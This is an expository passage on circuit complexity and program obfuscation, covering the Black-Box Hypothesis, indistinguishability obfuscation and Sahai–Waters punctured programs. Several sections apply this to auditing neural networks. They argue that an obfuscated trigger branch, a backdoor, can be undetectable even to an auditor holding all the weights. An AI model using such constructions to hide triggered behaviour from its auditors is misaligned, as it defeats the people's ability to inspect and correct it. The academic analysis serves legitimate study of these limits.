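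Satisfiability is infeasible to decide with queries alone. Williams (2011), in *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound*, imagines an adversary who answers 0 to every query until the last, which forces the person querying to try all 2^n inputs. Choosing queries at random hardly helps, as the password example showed. If P were equal to NP, satisfiability would be easy to decide from code but still infeasible from queries, and the Black-Box Hypothesis would be false. A proof of the hypothesis would therefore also prove that P differs from NP, which is still an open problem.

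Even a small advantage from reading a circuit's code would settle an open problem in complexity theory. Testing whether any n-bit input makes a circuit output 1, the satisfiability problem, takes about 2^n evaluations if every input is tried. Williams shows that if an algorithm could beat this by more than any polynomial factor for all polynomial-size circuits, then some problem in NEXP, the counterpart of NP for exponentially long solutions, would have no polynomial-size circuits. Complexity theorists expect this to be true but have not proved it. Williams found such an algorithm for ACC and proved the corresponding result for that class, which consists of constant-depth circuits that can also test whether the number of 1s among some bits is divisible by a fixed number. For ACC, code therefore provably gives an advantage over queries, though the algorithm still takes exponential time.

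### The version that is false

In a promise problem, the algorithm only has to be right on inputs of a specified kind and may answer anything on the rest. Barak and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, the Black-Box Hypothesis is false for promise problems. In their counterexample, the input is guaranteed to be a circuit that computes a function from their unobfuscatable family, and the task is to find one bit of that function's secret, which only the auditor can recover.

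This does not refute the main version, which does not promise that the circuit belongs to the family. The auditor can still run her extraction procedure on any circuit, but if the circuit lies outside the family, the result may depend on how its author wrote it, in which case it is not a semantic property. She could answer "no" for every circuit outside the family, but then she would have to recognise those circuits. A circuit might agree with a member of the family on every input except one, and checking for such an input is again a satisfiability problem.

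Barak and colleagues would like to disprove the promise version without assuming that one-way functions exist. If every problem in NP were easy, the promise version would be false because satisfiability would be easy. Proving it false under the assumption that some NP problem is hard would therefore show that it is false in every case.

### What a counterexample would imply

Disproving the main version also looks hard. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that it is false exactly when circuit satisfiability is at least somewhat easy. They proved that some kinds of counterexample would give a faster way to solve satisfiability.

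The argument uses the sensitivity of a property. A property is sensitive to an input of a function f if flipping f's output on that input alone changes whether f has the property. The sensitivity at f is the number of such inputs. For the property "outputs 1 on some input", the function that always outputs 0 has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any of its 2^n outputs gives it the property. Someone who can only query the function must query that exact input to detect a flipped output, so the number of queries they need is at least proportional to the sensitivity.

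Suppose an efficient algorithm A decides some property from code, and the property is highly sensitive at a function f that has a fairly small circuit. "Highly sensitive" means a sensitivity of at least 2^(δn) for some constant δ > 0, and "fairly small" means a size of 2^o(n), where o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n. Such a property would refute the Black-Box Hypothesis. It would also give the following test of whether a circuit C ever outputs 1:

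1. Replace C with a list of n circuits, using a randomised method due to Valiant and Vazirani. If C never outputs 1, neither does any circuit on the list. If C does output 1 somewhere, then with probability at least 1/2 some circuit on the list outputs 1 on exactly one input.
2. Choose a random string r and, for each circuit C_i on the list, build a circuit that computes f(x) ⊕ C_i(x ⊕ r). If C_i always outputs 0, this circuit computes f. If C_i outputs 1 on exactly one input, it computes f with one output flipped, and the random r makes every position for the flip equally likely.
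3. Run A on the circuit for f and on each of the new circuits. If any answer differs from the one for f, then C outputs 1 on some input.

When C never outputs 1, all these circuits compute f, so A gives the same answer for each. When exactly one input on which C outputs 1 remains after the first step, the flip changes f at a sensitive input with probability s/2^n, where s is the sensitivity. Every non-trivial counting property has a simple f with s at least half of 2^n, so a few repetitions are enough. If s is only 2^(δn), the test succeeds so rarely that repeating it would take exponential time. Impagliazzo and colleagues then use a more efficient way to raise the success rate, and obtain circuits of size 2^o(n) that decide satisfiability for n-input circuits of size 2^o(n). The result is a family of circuits, one for each n, because the circuit for f has to be supplied for each input length.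 Most researchers believe that satisfiability takes truly exponential time, so they would find such a family very surprising.

The result implies that if satisfiability has no polynomial-size circuits, no efficient algorithm can read a circuit and decide a non-trivial counting property, such as whether the circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs. Either auditor can still easily estimate the proportion by trying random inputs, but having the code doesn't make it feasible to decide borderline cases exactly. The conjecture remains open for properties that are sensitive only at functions with large circuits.

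### Analysts too weak to read the code

*Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) proves the hypothesis, with no unproved assumptions, for two restricted kinds of analyst, the algorithm that reads the code. The first is a polynomial-size, constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The second is a depth-two circuit that may also use majority gates, and is roughly a neural network with one hidden layer and weights of modest size. The circuits under analysis can be arbitrary. Neither kind of analyst can decide any semantic property except those that depend only on the number of input bits.

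The proof works by "input switching". Suppose a constant-depth analyst could decide a property that the always-0 circuit lacks and some circuit K has. Choose a function that constant-depth circuits of this size can't compute, such as parity, which is 1 when a string has an odd number of 1s. For any string y, write a circuit

$$D_y(x) = K(x) \wedge \mathrm{parity}(y)$$

with y wired in as constants. If y has odd parity, D_y computes the same function as K and has the property. Otherwise it always outputs 0 and lacks it. The analyst's verdict on D_y is therefore the parity of y. Producing the code of D_y takes almost no work, because most of it is the same for every y and each remaining bit depends on a single bit of y. The analyst combined with this simple wiring would be a constant-depth circuit that computes parity, which is impossible.

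This resembles the proof of Rice's theorem, with parity in place of halting. The analyst fails because the circuit contains a computation too hard for the analyst to carry out. The result doesn't apply to a human auditor with a computer, who can evaluate any circuit she reads, but it does apply to some simple automated tools. For example, no small classifier with one hidden layer can take the code of an arbitrary circuit as input and always decide correctly whether the circuit ever outputs 1.

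Chapman and Williams also prove a result for analysts as powerful as polynomial-size circuits. The programs being analyzed are circuits that take extra input bits alongside x and accept x if some setting of those bits makes the circuit output 1. For these programs, the hypothesis holds if and only if some problem in NP has no polynomial-size circuits, which most researchers believe.

### Searching for something that must exist

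Satisfiability is hard partly because a solution may not exist. Komargodski, Naor and Yogev (2017), in *White-Box vs. Black-Box Complexity of Search Problems*, study problems that always have a solution. In one, from Ramsey theory, any graph with 2^n vertices must contain n/2 vertices that are either all joined to one another or all unjoined. The task is to find such a set when the graph is too large to write out and is instead described by a small circuit that computes whether any two vertices are joined. Someone who can only query the circuit needs exponentially many queries. Komargodski and colleagues prove that the task is also infeasible for someone who has the circuit itself, provided collision-resistant hash functions exist. These functions shrink their input, so many pairs of inputs must share an output, but no efficient algorithm can find such a pair.

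The construction starts with a much smaller graph G on 2^(n/4) vertices that has no group of n/2 vertices all joined or all unjoined. A random graph of that size almost certainly qualifies, and there are ways to choose one with a short description. A hash function h maps each n-bit vertex of the large graph to a vertex of G, and two vertices u and v are joined in the large graph exactly when h(u) and h(v) are joined in G. Suppose someone finds a solution in the large graph. If h sent its n/2 vertices to n/2 different vertices of G, those would form a group that G does not contain. So at least two of them have the same hash value, which is a collision. The solver can read all the code for h and G, and Komargodski and colleagues stress that their proof uses no obfuscation.

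They also describe a search problem that takes exponentially many queries but that an efficient algorithm can solve from any code for the function. The advantage of code is smaller than this suggests, because the exponential number of queries is needed only for functions that have no small circuit. When the circuit is small and a solution is guaranteed, someone who can only make queries but has unlimited computing time needs only polynomially many. The difficulty for such problems is working out what the answers imply. Satisfiability has no similar bound on queries, because a single unqueried input can change the answer.

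### A circuit with nothing hidden

A simple circuit shows how little complete access to code may reveal about behaviour. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to 256. (A practical candidate uses its input as a key for the AES cipher and encrypts two fixed blocks, which takes some tens of thousands of gates.) Let y be a 256-bit string, and define

$$C_y(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } G(x)=y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

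The programmer writes the circuit as clearly as possible, labelling the gates of G and giving y in the comments. The auditor understands every part of it and wants to know whether any input makes the circuit output 1.

The answer depends on where y came from. If the programmer picked a random seed s and set y = G(s), then the circuit outputs 1 on s. If the programmer picked y uniformly at random, there is almost certainly no such input. G has at most 2^128 different outputs among 2^256 possible strings, so the chance that y is one of them is at most

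$$\frac{2^{128}}{2^{256}}=2^{-128}\approx 3\times 10^{-39}$$

The auditor can't tell which of these happened. If an efficient algorithm A could distinguish the two cases by reading the circuit, anyone could efficiently test whether a string y was random or came from G by writing out C_y and running A on it. But G is a pseudorandom generator, so by definition no efficient test can do this.

The auditor knew that the password program storing f(w) accepted some input, but she doesn't know whether this circuit accepts any. Better interpretability tools would not help, because she already has a full and correct explanation of how the circuit works. She lacks the result of a search that would take up to 2^128 steps.

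She still learns more from reading the code than her colleague learns from queries. To him, both versions look like a circuit that always outputs 0. She can see that the circuit compares G(x) with a stored string and could output 1 only if they match, and that it may be worth asking the programmer why the comparison is there. She can also make the circuit always output 0 by removing the comparison, without finding out whether any input would have produced a match.

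### Whether any input makes a network do X

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any input makes a network do X, such as output a forbidden string. If a circuit can recognise X in the network's output, the auditor can attach it to the network's own circuit and ask whether the combined circuit ever outputs 1. This is a circuit satisfiability problem, so unless P = NP, no efficient method answers it correctly for every network, even with all the weights. If pseudorandom generators exist, there are also easily built networks for which no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing, since neurons can compute C_y.

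Anyone who finds an input that triggers X can show it to both auditors, who can each check it by running the network. But the auditor who can only run the network can't rely on anyone's help to confirm that no input triggers X. In *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious*, Aaronson notes that no exchange of polynomial length, even with an all-knowing prover, can convince someone limited to queries that a function is 0 everywhere. With the code, there is sometimes a short proof. For instance, if a circuit's final gate computes the AND of a bit and its negation, the circuit never outputs 1. Researchers have also used weights to verify exact claims about all inputs of small networks.

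Researchers know whether code helps for some restricted kinds of program. Impagliazzo and colleagues give the example of read-once branching programs, flowcharts that test each input bit at most once along any path. Such a program accepts some input exactly when a path leads from the start to an accepting end. Checking this is quick with the code but can take exponentially many queries without it. By contrast, code doesn't help with formulas made of AND and OR in which each of n input bits appears once, because someone without the code can reconstruct the formula from about n² queries. So even a proof of the Black-Box Hypothesis would not show that weights are useless for auditing trained networks, because the hypothesis is about methods that work on every circuit, and training may produce only networks that are easier to analyse.

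## Indistinguishability obfuscation and what it hides

The auditor who read the circuit C_y could not tell whether any input makes it output 1, but she could see that it compares G(x) with a stored string. An obfuscator might hide the comparison as well. No obfuscator achieves VBB for every program, but Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker requirement, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which their impossibility proof does not rule out. iO hides which of several equivalent programs the programmer started from.

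### The definition

Two of the conditions are the same as for VBB: O(C) must compute the same function as C and may be at most polynomially larger. The third condition is new. For every efficient algorithm A there must be a negligible function α such that, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have the same size k and give the same output on every input,

$$\Bigl|\Pr[A(O(C_1))=1]-\Pr[A(O(C_2))=1]\Bigr|\le \alpha(k)$$

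Suppose a programmer has two circuits of equal size that double a number, one by addition and the other by shifting digits. He picks one by coin toss, obfuscates it and publishes the result. Under indistinguishability obfuscation, an auditor who has both original circuits can guess which one he used with a probability only negligibly better than one half. The definition involves no simulator and no queries.

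So iO hides facts about code that don't affect its behaviour, such as whether a network reaches its answers through a particular intermediate step. If another program of the same size gives the same answers without that step, nobody can efficiently tell from the obfuscated code which of the two was obfuscated. Barak and colleagues show that iO would also remove watermarks, which are marks a vendor embeds in a program's code without changing its function. If a pirate obfuscates the marked program, nobody can efficiently distinguish the result from an obfuscated unmarked copy of the same size, so a detector that finds no mark in that copy will find none in the pirate's version either.

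The two circuits must be the same size because an obfuscator may turn longer programs into longer code, and anyone can see how long the code is. A programmer can easily meet this condition by padding the smaller circuit with gates that do nothing. The requirement that the circuits behave identically is much stricter. If they differ on even one of 2^128 inputs, the definition guarantees nothing about them. Checking whether two arbitrary circuits agree on every input is as hard as satisfiability, so cryptographers usually work with pairs that agree by construction.

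Any VBB obfuscator also achieves iO. A simulator given only a circuit's size and query access to it behaves identically on C₁ and C₂. The adversary's behaviour on each obfuscated circuit is close to the simulator's, so the adversary must behave nearly the same on both.

### A slow obfuscator that hides little

iO is easy to achieve if the obfuscator has unlimited time. Barak and colleagues describe one that lists all circuits of the same size as C in dictionary order and outputs the first that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of equal size give the same obfuscated circuit, so even a reader with unlimited time can't tell which one went in. Starting the list with the smallest circuits also works. But there are more than 10^350 ways to write down a circuit of 100 gates on 20 input bits, and the obfuscator may have to compare each with C on about a million inputs.

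Goldwasser and Rothblum point out in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* that this obfuscator could be made efficient if P equaled NP. Whether two circuits differ on some input is an NP question, so it would be easy to answer. An easy test for equivalence would also make it an NP question whether some equivalent circuit of a given size has a description that begins with a given string, because the circuit itself serves as the proof. The obfuscator could therefore find the first equivalent circuit of that size by building its description one bit at a time.

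So iO could exist even in a world without one-way functions, where almost no cryptography would work. In that world it would hide very little. The smallest circuit for the password function takes the OR of the input bits where the password has a 0, negates the result, and takes the AND of that with the remaining bits. Anyone can read the password from this circuit. The slow obfuscator outputs such a circuit even if the programmer started with the version that stores only f(w), so it makes that program easier to understand.

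Goldwasser and Rothblum give an example that needs no assumption about P and NP. An ordered binary decision diagram is a flowchart that tests input bits in a fixed order, each at most once along any path. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, and a fast algorithm computes it from any other diagram for the function. An obfuscator that outputs the smallest diagram therefore achieves iO perfectly and efficiently for this restricted kind of program. But in a diagram for the password function, only one path leads to acceptance, and the tests along it reveal the password. An obfuscator that outputs such diagrams therefore cannot achieve VBB for password functions, though one that outputs a more complex kind of program might.

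### Why no other obfuscator hides more

Goldwasser and Rothblum defined another goal, best-possible obfuscation, which sounds more ambitious than iO. For every efficient algorithm L (the learner), there must be an efficient simulator S such that, whenever C₁ and C₂ have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can distinguish L(O(C₁)) from S(C₂). The simulator receives the code of C₂, not just answers to queries. So anything the learner can work out from the obfuscated program could also be worked out from any equivalent program of the same size as the original.

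For efficient obfuscators, best-possible obfuscation is equivalent to iO. If O achieves iO, the simulator can obfuscate C₂ with O and run the learner on the result. Since O(C₁) and O(C₂) are indistinguishable, the learner's outputs on them are too. Conversely, if O is best-possible, consider a learner that outputs the code it receives. Both O(C₁) and O(C₂) are then indistinguishable from S(C₂), and therefore from each other.

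The simulator has to run O, so the first half of the proof fails if O is slow. This is why the slow obfuscator can reveal a password that an equivalent program hides.

The comparison so far is with programs of the same size as the original, but a better obfuscator might produce larger ones. Padding extends the argument to these. Suppose someone invents an obfuscator O′ that hides more than any other and whose output for a circuit C has at most q(|C|) gates, for some polynomial q. Barak and colleagues, and the lecture notes *Program Obfuscation II*, compare it with O as follows:

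1. Pad C to q(|C|) gates and obfuscate it with O. Suppose an adversary A can work out some fact about C from the result.
2. O′(C), padded if necessary, has the same size and computes the same function. By iO, A must succeed almost as often when given O(O′(C)).
3. Anyone who has O′(C) can apply O to it and run A on the result. So O′(C) reveals the same fact.

So O applied to the padded program hides everything O′ hides. The programmer doesn't need to know how O′ works, only how large its output can be. In Barak and colleagues' version, O′ can take unlimited time, as long as O is efficient. More padding gives a stronger guarantee because the comparison then includes larger equivalent programs. If any obfuscator achieves VBB for some class of programs, an efficient iO obfuscator with enough padding does too.

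iO can protect a stored password even when the original program reveals it. In the plain circuit, the positions of the NOT gates give away w. Suppose the programmer pads this circuit to the size of the one that stores f(w), then applies an efficient iO obfuscator. Anyone who could recover w from the result could also recover it from an obfuscated copy of the f(w) circuit. Since anyone can make that copy from f(w) alone, recovering w would mean inverting f. The password is therefore as safe as if the programmer had used f, although f appears nowhere in his program. Without the padding, there might be no equivalent program of the right size that hides the password, in which case the argument would not apply.

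*Program Obfuscation II* uses similar reasoning to build a time-lock puzzle, which nobody can solve much faster than by running it. The puzzle is an obfuscated program that waits for T steps and then outputs a string s. Before obfuscation, s is visible in the code. A second program spends the T steps on a yes-or-no computation that is assumed to need T consecutive steps, then outputs s only if the answer is yes. If the answer is yes, the two programs are equivalent, so their obfuscations are indistinguishable. If it is no, the second program never outputs s, and its obfuscation is indistinguishable from that of a program that doesn't contain s. Anyone who could extract s from the puzzle quickly could therefore find the answer quickly, which contradicts the assumption. Here, having the code gives the auditor no substantial shortcut over running it. The construction needs an obfuscator for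 Turing machines whose output size doesn't grow with the machine's running time, which cryptographers know how to build from iO for circuits.

### Limits on efficient obfuscators

The slow obfuscator's guarantee holds against readers with unlimited time. Goldwasser and Rothblum prove that an efficient obfuscator is very unlikely to achieve even an approximate version of this guarantee, called statistical iO. In statistical iO, the obfuscated versions of two equivalent circuits have nearly the same probability distribution, so even a reader with unlimited time can't reliably tell them apart.

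If an efficient obfuscator achieved statistical iO even for 3-CNF formulas, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. A 3-CNF formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of three variables or their negations. The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by how many times "there is" and "for all" alternate in stating them. Satisfiability is on the first level, because a formula is satisfiable if there is an input that makes it true. Deciding whether a circuit has a smaller equivalent is on the second, because it has one if there is a smaller circuit that agrees with it for all inputs. A collapse to the second level would mean that further alternations never make problems harder, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

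The proof is simplest if we assume that the two distributions are exactly the same and that the obfuscator never changes a program's function. Suppose someone wants to prove that no input satisfies a formula φ. They take a formula ψ of the same size that is obviously unsatisfiable, and look for coin tosses r and r′ such that

$$O(\varphi;r)=O(\psi;r')$$

where O(φ; r) is the obfuscator's output on φ when its coin tosses are r. If φ is unsatisfiable, both formulas are always 0, their obfuscations have the same distribution, and such r and r′ must exist. If φ is satisfiable, the formulas compute different functions, so their obfuscations can never coincide. The pair (r, r′) would therefore be a short, easily checked proof that φ is unsatisfiable. Complexity theorists doubt that every unsatisfiable formula has a proof like this. When the distributions are only close, an interactive proof takes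 the place of the pair (r, r′), and the conclusion becomes the collapse to the second level.

Efficient iO for general circuits must therefore depend, like most encryption, on readers having limited time. The negative result for best-possible obfuscation applies even to slow obfuscators, because its proof uses only the simulator, which must be efficient even if the obfuscator is not.

Goldwasser and Rothblum also show that iO is impossible if programs can call an outside component R that computes a truly random function and a reader can watch those calls. Suppose a program openly stores a string r and the value y = R(p, r) for a secret password p, and accepts x if R(x, r) = y. The choice of r does not affect which input the program accepts. The obfuscator is given y but not p, so its output still has to call R on (x, r) for nearly every x. A reader who watches these calls learns r and can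 therefore tell apart equivalent programs that use different strings. The proof does not carry over to ordinary programs, where the reader may be unable to recognise the step that corresponds to a call to R. But it suggests that a general obfuscator would need to hide complex internal computations.

### A branch that no efficient reader can detect

The definition of iO guarantees nothing about programs that behave differently. Even so, iO can sometimes hide a difference in behaviour. Let P be any program with 128-bit inputs, Q another program with different outputs, and G a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to 256. For a 256-bit string y, define

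$$P_y(x)=\begin{cases} Q(x) & \text{if } G(x)=y\\ P(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This adds a branch to P that runs Q when an input passes the same test as in the circuit C_y. Let P⁺ be P padded to the size of P_y. The argument that iO hides the branch compares three obfuscated programs:

1. Start with O(P⁺), which has no branch.
2. Replace it with O(P_y), where y is uniformly random. With probability at least 1 − 2^−128, no input x satisfies G(x) = y. The branch is then dead code, P_y and P⁺ compute the same function, and iO makes their obfuscations indistinguishable.
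3. Replace the random y with G(s) for a random seed s. The branch is now live, because the input s activates it. As with C_y, if an efficient reader could notice this change, anyone could use her to tell the output of G from a random string, this time by obfuscating P_y before showing it to her.

Adding up the gaps for a general seed length n gives, for every efficient reader A,

$$\Bigl|\Pr[A(O(P^{+}))=1]-\Pr[A(O(P_{G(s)}))=1]\Bigr|\le 2^{-n}+\alpha_{O}+\alpha_{G}$$

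where α_O and α_G are the negligible gaps allowed by the security of the obfuscator and of the generator. So the auditor can't distinguish a program with no branch from one that runs Q on the input s, even if she has the source code of P, Q and G. The input s is a trigger, a rare input on which the program departs from its usual behaviour.

She can't find the trigger either, because if she could, she would run the program on it, see that the output differed from P's, and conclude that the branch was there. With C_y, she could see the comparison and cut it out, but now she can't tell whether there is one. Her colleague would have to guess the trigger like a 128-bit password, and her access to the code gives her no significant advantage over him in detecting the branch. Cryptographers have since adapted the argument to neural networks.

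The third step works only if s appears nowhere else in the program, because the security of G is guaranteed only against someone who has no other information about s.

### Punctured programs

The same steps can also be used in reverse, to turn a live branch into a dead one so that a secret can be deleted from it. Amit Sahai and Brent Waters used this idea in 2014 to build public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. *Program Obfuscation II* gives their construction and proof.

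Publishing an obfuscated encryption program for the private-key scheme used in the impossibility proof would not keep messages secret, however good the obfuscator is. Given a message m and a random string r, the program outputs r together with F_K(r) ⊕ m, where F_K is a pseudorandom function with secret key K. An eavesdropper sees r in the encrypted message, runs the public program on r with a message of all zeros, and gets F_K(r). She can then recover m without looking at the code.

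Sahai and Waters's program first computes y = G(r) and then outputs

$$\bigl(y,\; F_K(y)\oplus m\bigr)$$

The eavesdropper now sees y but can't find r, so she can't make the program compute F_K(y) again. The owner of K computes F_K(y) directly and removes the mask.

But the public program contains K, and the definition of iO does not explicitly guarantee that K stays hidden. The proof that it stays hidden well enough requires a pseudorandom function that can be punctured. This means that from the key K and a point y\*, one can produce a punctured key that computes F_K everywhere except at y\*, and the value at y\* still looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. The standard tree construction of pseudorandom functions allows this. The punctured key consists of the strings just off the path from K to F_K(y\*), one for each bit of y\*. These strings are enough to compute every value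 except the one at y\*.

Suppose the eavesdropper has intercepted one message, encrypted with y\* = G(r\*). The proof changes what she sees in four steps:

1. Replace K in the program with the key punctured at y\*, and add a branch that supplies the stored value F_K(y\*) whenever y = y\*. The program computes the same function as before, so iO hides the change.
2. Replace y\* with a uniformly random string, both in the program and in the intercepted message. The seed r\* appears nowhere else, so the security of G hides this change.
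3. The branch is now almost certainly dead, since a random y\* is very unlikely to be an output of G. Delete the stored value from it. The function again stays the same, so iO hides the deletion.
4. The program no longer contains any information that would help to compute F_K(y\*). To the eavesdropper this value is indistinguishable from a random string, and a message masked with a random string is completely hidden.

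She can't notice any of these steps, so the original encrypted message must have hidden m too. This doesn't contradict Barak and colleagues' result that no obfuscator can safely convert every private-key scheme into a public-key one, because Sahai and Waters designed a particular scheme so that a series of equivalent programs leads from the real program to one that doesn't contain the secret value. iO protects a secret in a program when a series like this exists, and the programmer has to find it.

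### Why iO survives the impossibility of VBB

Virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation guarantees that a program's code reveals nothing beyond what queries reveal, whatever the program, whereas indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) guarantees only that the obfuscated code reveals no more than any equivalent program of similar size. Goldwasser and Rothblum acknowledge that this gives "no absolute guarantee" about what stays hidden. If every such equivalent program reveals a secret, the obfuscated code does too.

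This happens with unobfuscatable functions. The auditor can rebuild the original source from any program that computes such a function, including one produced by an iO obfuscator. This violates the security guarantee of VBB but not that of iO. If she is given obfuscations of two equivalent circuits of equal size, her procedure rebuilds the same source from both, because its result depends only on the function they compute. She learns everything about the function but can't tell which circuit each obfuscation came from.

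The simpler proof with two programs doesn't contradict iO either. In that proof, the auditor tells C apart from the all-zeros program Z, but the definition of iO doesn't apply to this pair because they differ on the secret input a. Although C is just Z with a special case for one secret input, the dead-branch argument doesn't show that the difference is hidden. Its third step fails because D also contains a and uses it to test other programs, so replacing the information about a in C with a random string would be detectable.

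Pseudorandom functions show how much iO and VBB differ. Bitansky and colleagues used iO to rule out VBB with auxiliary input for every pseudorandom function, yet Sahai and Waters use iO to publish a program containing a pseudorandom function's key. Their proof requires iO to hide only the function's value at one point that the eavesdropper can't make the program reach.

iO also leaves a program's behaviour as open to testing as before. If a branch runs on one input in a million, three million random tests will find it with a probability of about 95 per cent, whether or not anyone has obfuscated the code. The auditor can run these tests too. An obfuscator can therefore hide a special case from her only if the inputs that activate it are also too hard to find by testing.

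## Whether such obfuscators exist and what they cost

Hiding a trigger or a key with iO requires an efficient obfuscator that achieves iO. Nobody has proved that one exists, but cryptographers have designed one that is secure if a few well-studied problems are hard. Some have started to write implementations, but these so far handle only tiny programs.

### From the first candidate to well-studied assumptions

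Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and colleagues proposed the first candidate iO for general programs in 2013, twelve years after Barak and colleagues defined iO. It used multilinear maps, which encode numbers so that anyone can add and multiply the hidden values a limited number of times and test whether the result is zero. The encodings contain random noise, and each test that finds a zero reveals a little about that noise. Attackers wrote these leaks as equations and solved them for the secrets. The assumption behind the 2013 candidate turned out to be insecure (Lu, Mazor and colleagues, 2026, *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*).

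Other candidates followed, and attackers broke several of their assumptions too. According to Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, every construction before theirs needed a new assumption invented for the purpose. Theirs needs four, all of which cryptographers had already used for other things:

- **Learning with errors (LWE).** Someone picks a secret list of numbers and publishes many linear equations about it, modulo a large number, with a small random error in every equation. No efficient algorithm can tell the results from random numbers.
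- **Learning parity with noise (LPN).** This also concerns noisy linear equations, but most of them are exactly right and a small fraction are completely random. If the secret has ℓ entries, the fraction is 1/ℓ^δ for some δ between 0 and 1.
- **A very simple pseudorandom generator.** It stretches n bits to n^(1+τ) for some τ > 0, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits. Oded Goldreich proposed generators of this kind about 20 years earlier.
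- **SXDH, an assumption about bilinear groups.** In these groups one can publish g^x without revealing x. An operation called a pairing multiplies two hidden numbers, one from each of two groups, but the result lands in a third group where it can't be paired again. SXDH states that within either of the first two groups, nobody can efficiently distinguish g^(xy) from a random element, even given g^x and g^y.

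The assumptions must hold in a "subexponential" form. Let λ be the security parameter, which sets key lengths. For some constant c > 0, any attacker who runs for up to 2^(λ^c) steps must have an advantage of at most about 2^(−λ^c).

In the version published in 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai replaced SXDH with DLIN, an older assumption about bilinear groups. Later that year they removed LWE from the list of assumptions, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from LPN over F_p, DLIN, and PRGs in NC^0*. Sora Suegami belongs to Machina iO, an Ethereum Foundation team trying to make iO practical. Suegami's *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)* also lists a 2025 construction from bilinear maps and variants of LPN.

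All these assumptions could turn out to be false. They are false if P equals NP, although iO would still exist in that case.

### Building the program from encrypted steps

Jain, Lin and Sahai first build functional encryption, in which each circuit f has its own secret key. Someone with that key can learn f(m) from an encryption of m but nothing else about m, whereas the secret key in ordinary encryption reveals the whole message.

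Pairings allow only one multiplication between hidden values. Earlier work had shown that this is enough if one also has a pseudorandom generator whose output takes only one such multiplication to compute. The simple generator G doesn't qualify as it stands, because an output bit that depends on five seed bits may need the product of all five. Jain, Lin and Sahai therefore publish the seed σ in masked form:

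$$b = sA + e + \sigma$$

Here A is a public random matrix, s is a secret list, and e is the LPN error, which is zero in most places. Anyone who knows s can compute b − sA, which equals σ wherever e is zero. Applying G to b − sA gives a polynomial in the entries of s with public coefficients. Since s is much shorter than σ, the constructor can store products of the entries of s in advance, so that each term requires multiplying only two stored products.

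The result is wrong wherever an error in e affects it. For example, if ℓ is 10,000 and δ is 1/2, one in 100 entries of e is random, and about 5 per cent of the outputs that depend on five bits are affected. Because the affected outputs are rare, the constructor can store the corrections in compressed form and expand them, again with one multiplication between hidden values.

To turn functional encryption into an obfuscator, the programmer encrypts the circuit C together with an empty string, and publishes this ciphertext with one key for each of the n input bits and a final key. Applying the first key produces two new ciphertexts, one containing C and the string 0, the other containing C and the string 1. The user keeps the one that matches her first input bit, applies the second key to it, and continues this way through the remaining bits. After n steps she has an encryption of C and her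 whole input x, and the final key reveals C(x). Each evaluation follows only one of 2^n possible paths, as in the tree construction of pseudorandom functions.

Every key except the last has a function that runs the encryption algorithm. If encrypting a message took as long as running the circuit that a later key applies to it, the size of these functions would multiply at every level, and the first key would be exponentially large. The method therefore needs ciphertexts that are short and quick to produce compared with those circuits. Prabhanjan Ananth and Abhishek Jain, and separately Nir Bitansky and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, showed in 2015 that functional encryption of this kind is enough for iO.

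### Proofs that go through every input

The usual security proof changes the obfuscated program one input at a time. To get from C₁ to an equivalent circuit C₂, it considers programs that run C₂ on all inputs up to some point and C₁ on the rest, and moves that point forward by one input at each step. For n-bit inputs this takes 2^n steps. If an attacker's advantage at each step is at most ε, the total is at most

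$$2^n\cdot\varepsilon$$

This is only useful if ε is far smaller than 2^−n, which is why the assumptions have to be subexponential. If ε is 2^(−√λ), then λ must be larger than n², which is 16,384 for a 128-bit input. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 1,561 bits, so λ would have to be above 2.4 million. The obfuscated program grows with λ, so long inputs make it much larger.

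*On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, by Jain, Jin and colleagues, describes an informal reason to expect this loss, called the "input-size barrier". A security proof has to show how to convert any method of distinguishing two obfuscated programs into an algorithm that breaks, say, LWE. But if the programs differ on even one input, someone who knows that input can distinguish them without being able to break LWE. The conversion must therefore work only when the programs are equivalent, and checking that can take 2^n steps.

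In 2022 Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin avoided the barrier for pairs of programs whose equivalence can be proved in PV, Stephen Cook's formal theory for reasoning about efficient algorithms. For any input length, one can efficiently turn such a proof into a proof in propositional logic that the programs agree on all inputs of that length. The propositional proof has only polynomially many lines, and the security argument can go through those lines instead of the inputs. The size of the obfuscated program then no longer depends on the length of its input.

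Some pairs of equivalent programs have no such proof, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. This matters for the argument about hiding a trigger behind a dead branch, because the branch is dead only if a random string is not an output of the generator, and there may be no short proof of that. Jain, Jin and colleagues report that many uses of iO involve pairs of programs without a PV proof of equivalence. In several applications, they avoid this problem by adding cryptographic tools whose correctness can be proved in PV.

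Until recently, constructions of this kind used subexponentially secure iO for circuits. Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, give the first that needs only polynomially secure iO for circuits, along with other standard assumptions. They change an obfuscated function on all its inputs at once by using function secret sharing, which splits a function into shares. Each share alone hides the function, but the shares' outputs add up to the function's output. They can also use a variant of iO that is efficiently falsifiable, meaning that an efficient test can confirm a successful attack. No such test is known for ordinary iO, because it would have to check that the attacker's two programs are equivalent.

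### Candidates that might resist quantum computers

A large quantum computer could break the assumptions about bilinear groups. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh, 2026) reports that no construction from well-founded assumptions is known to avoid this weakness.

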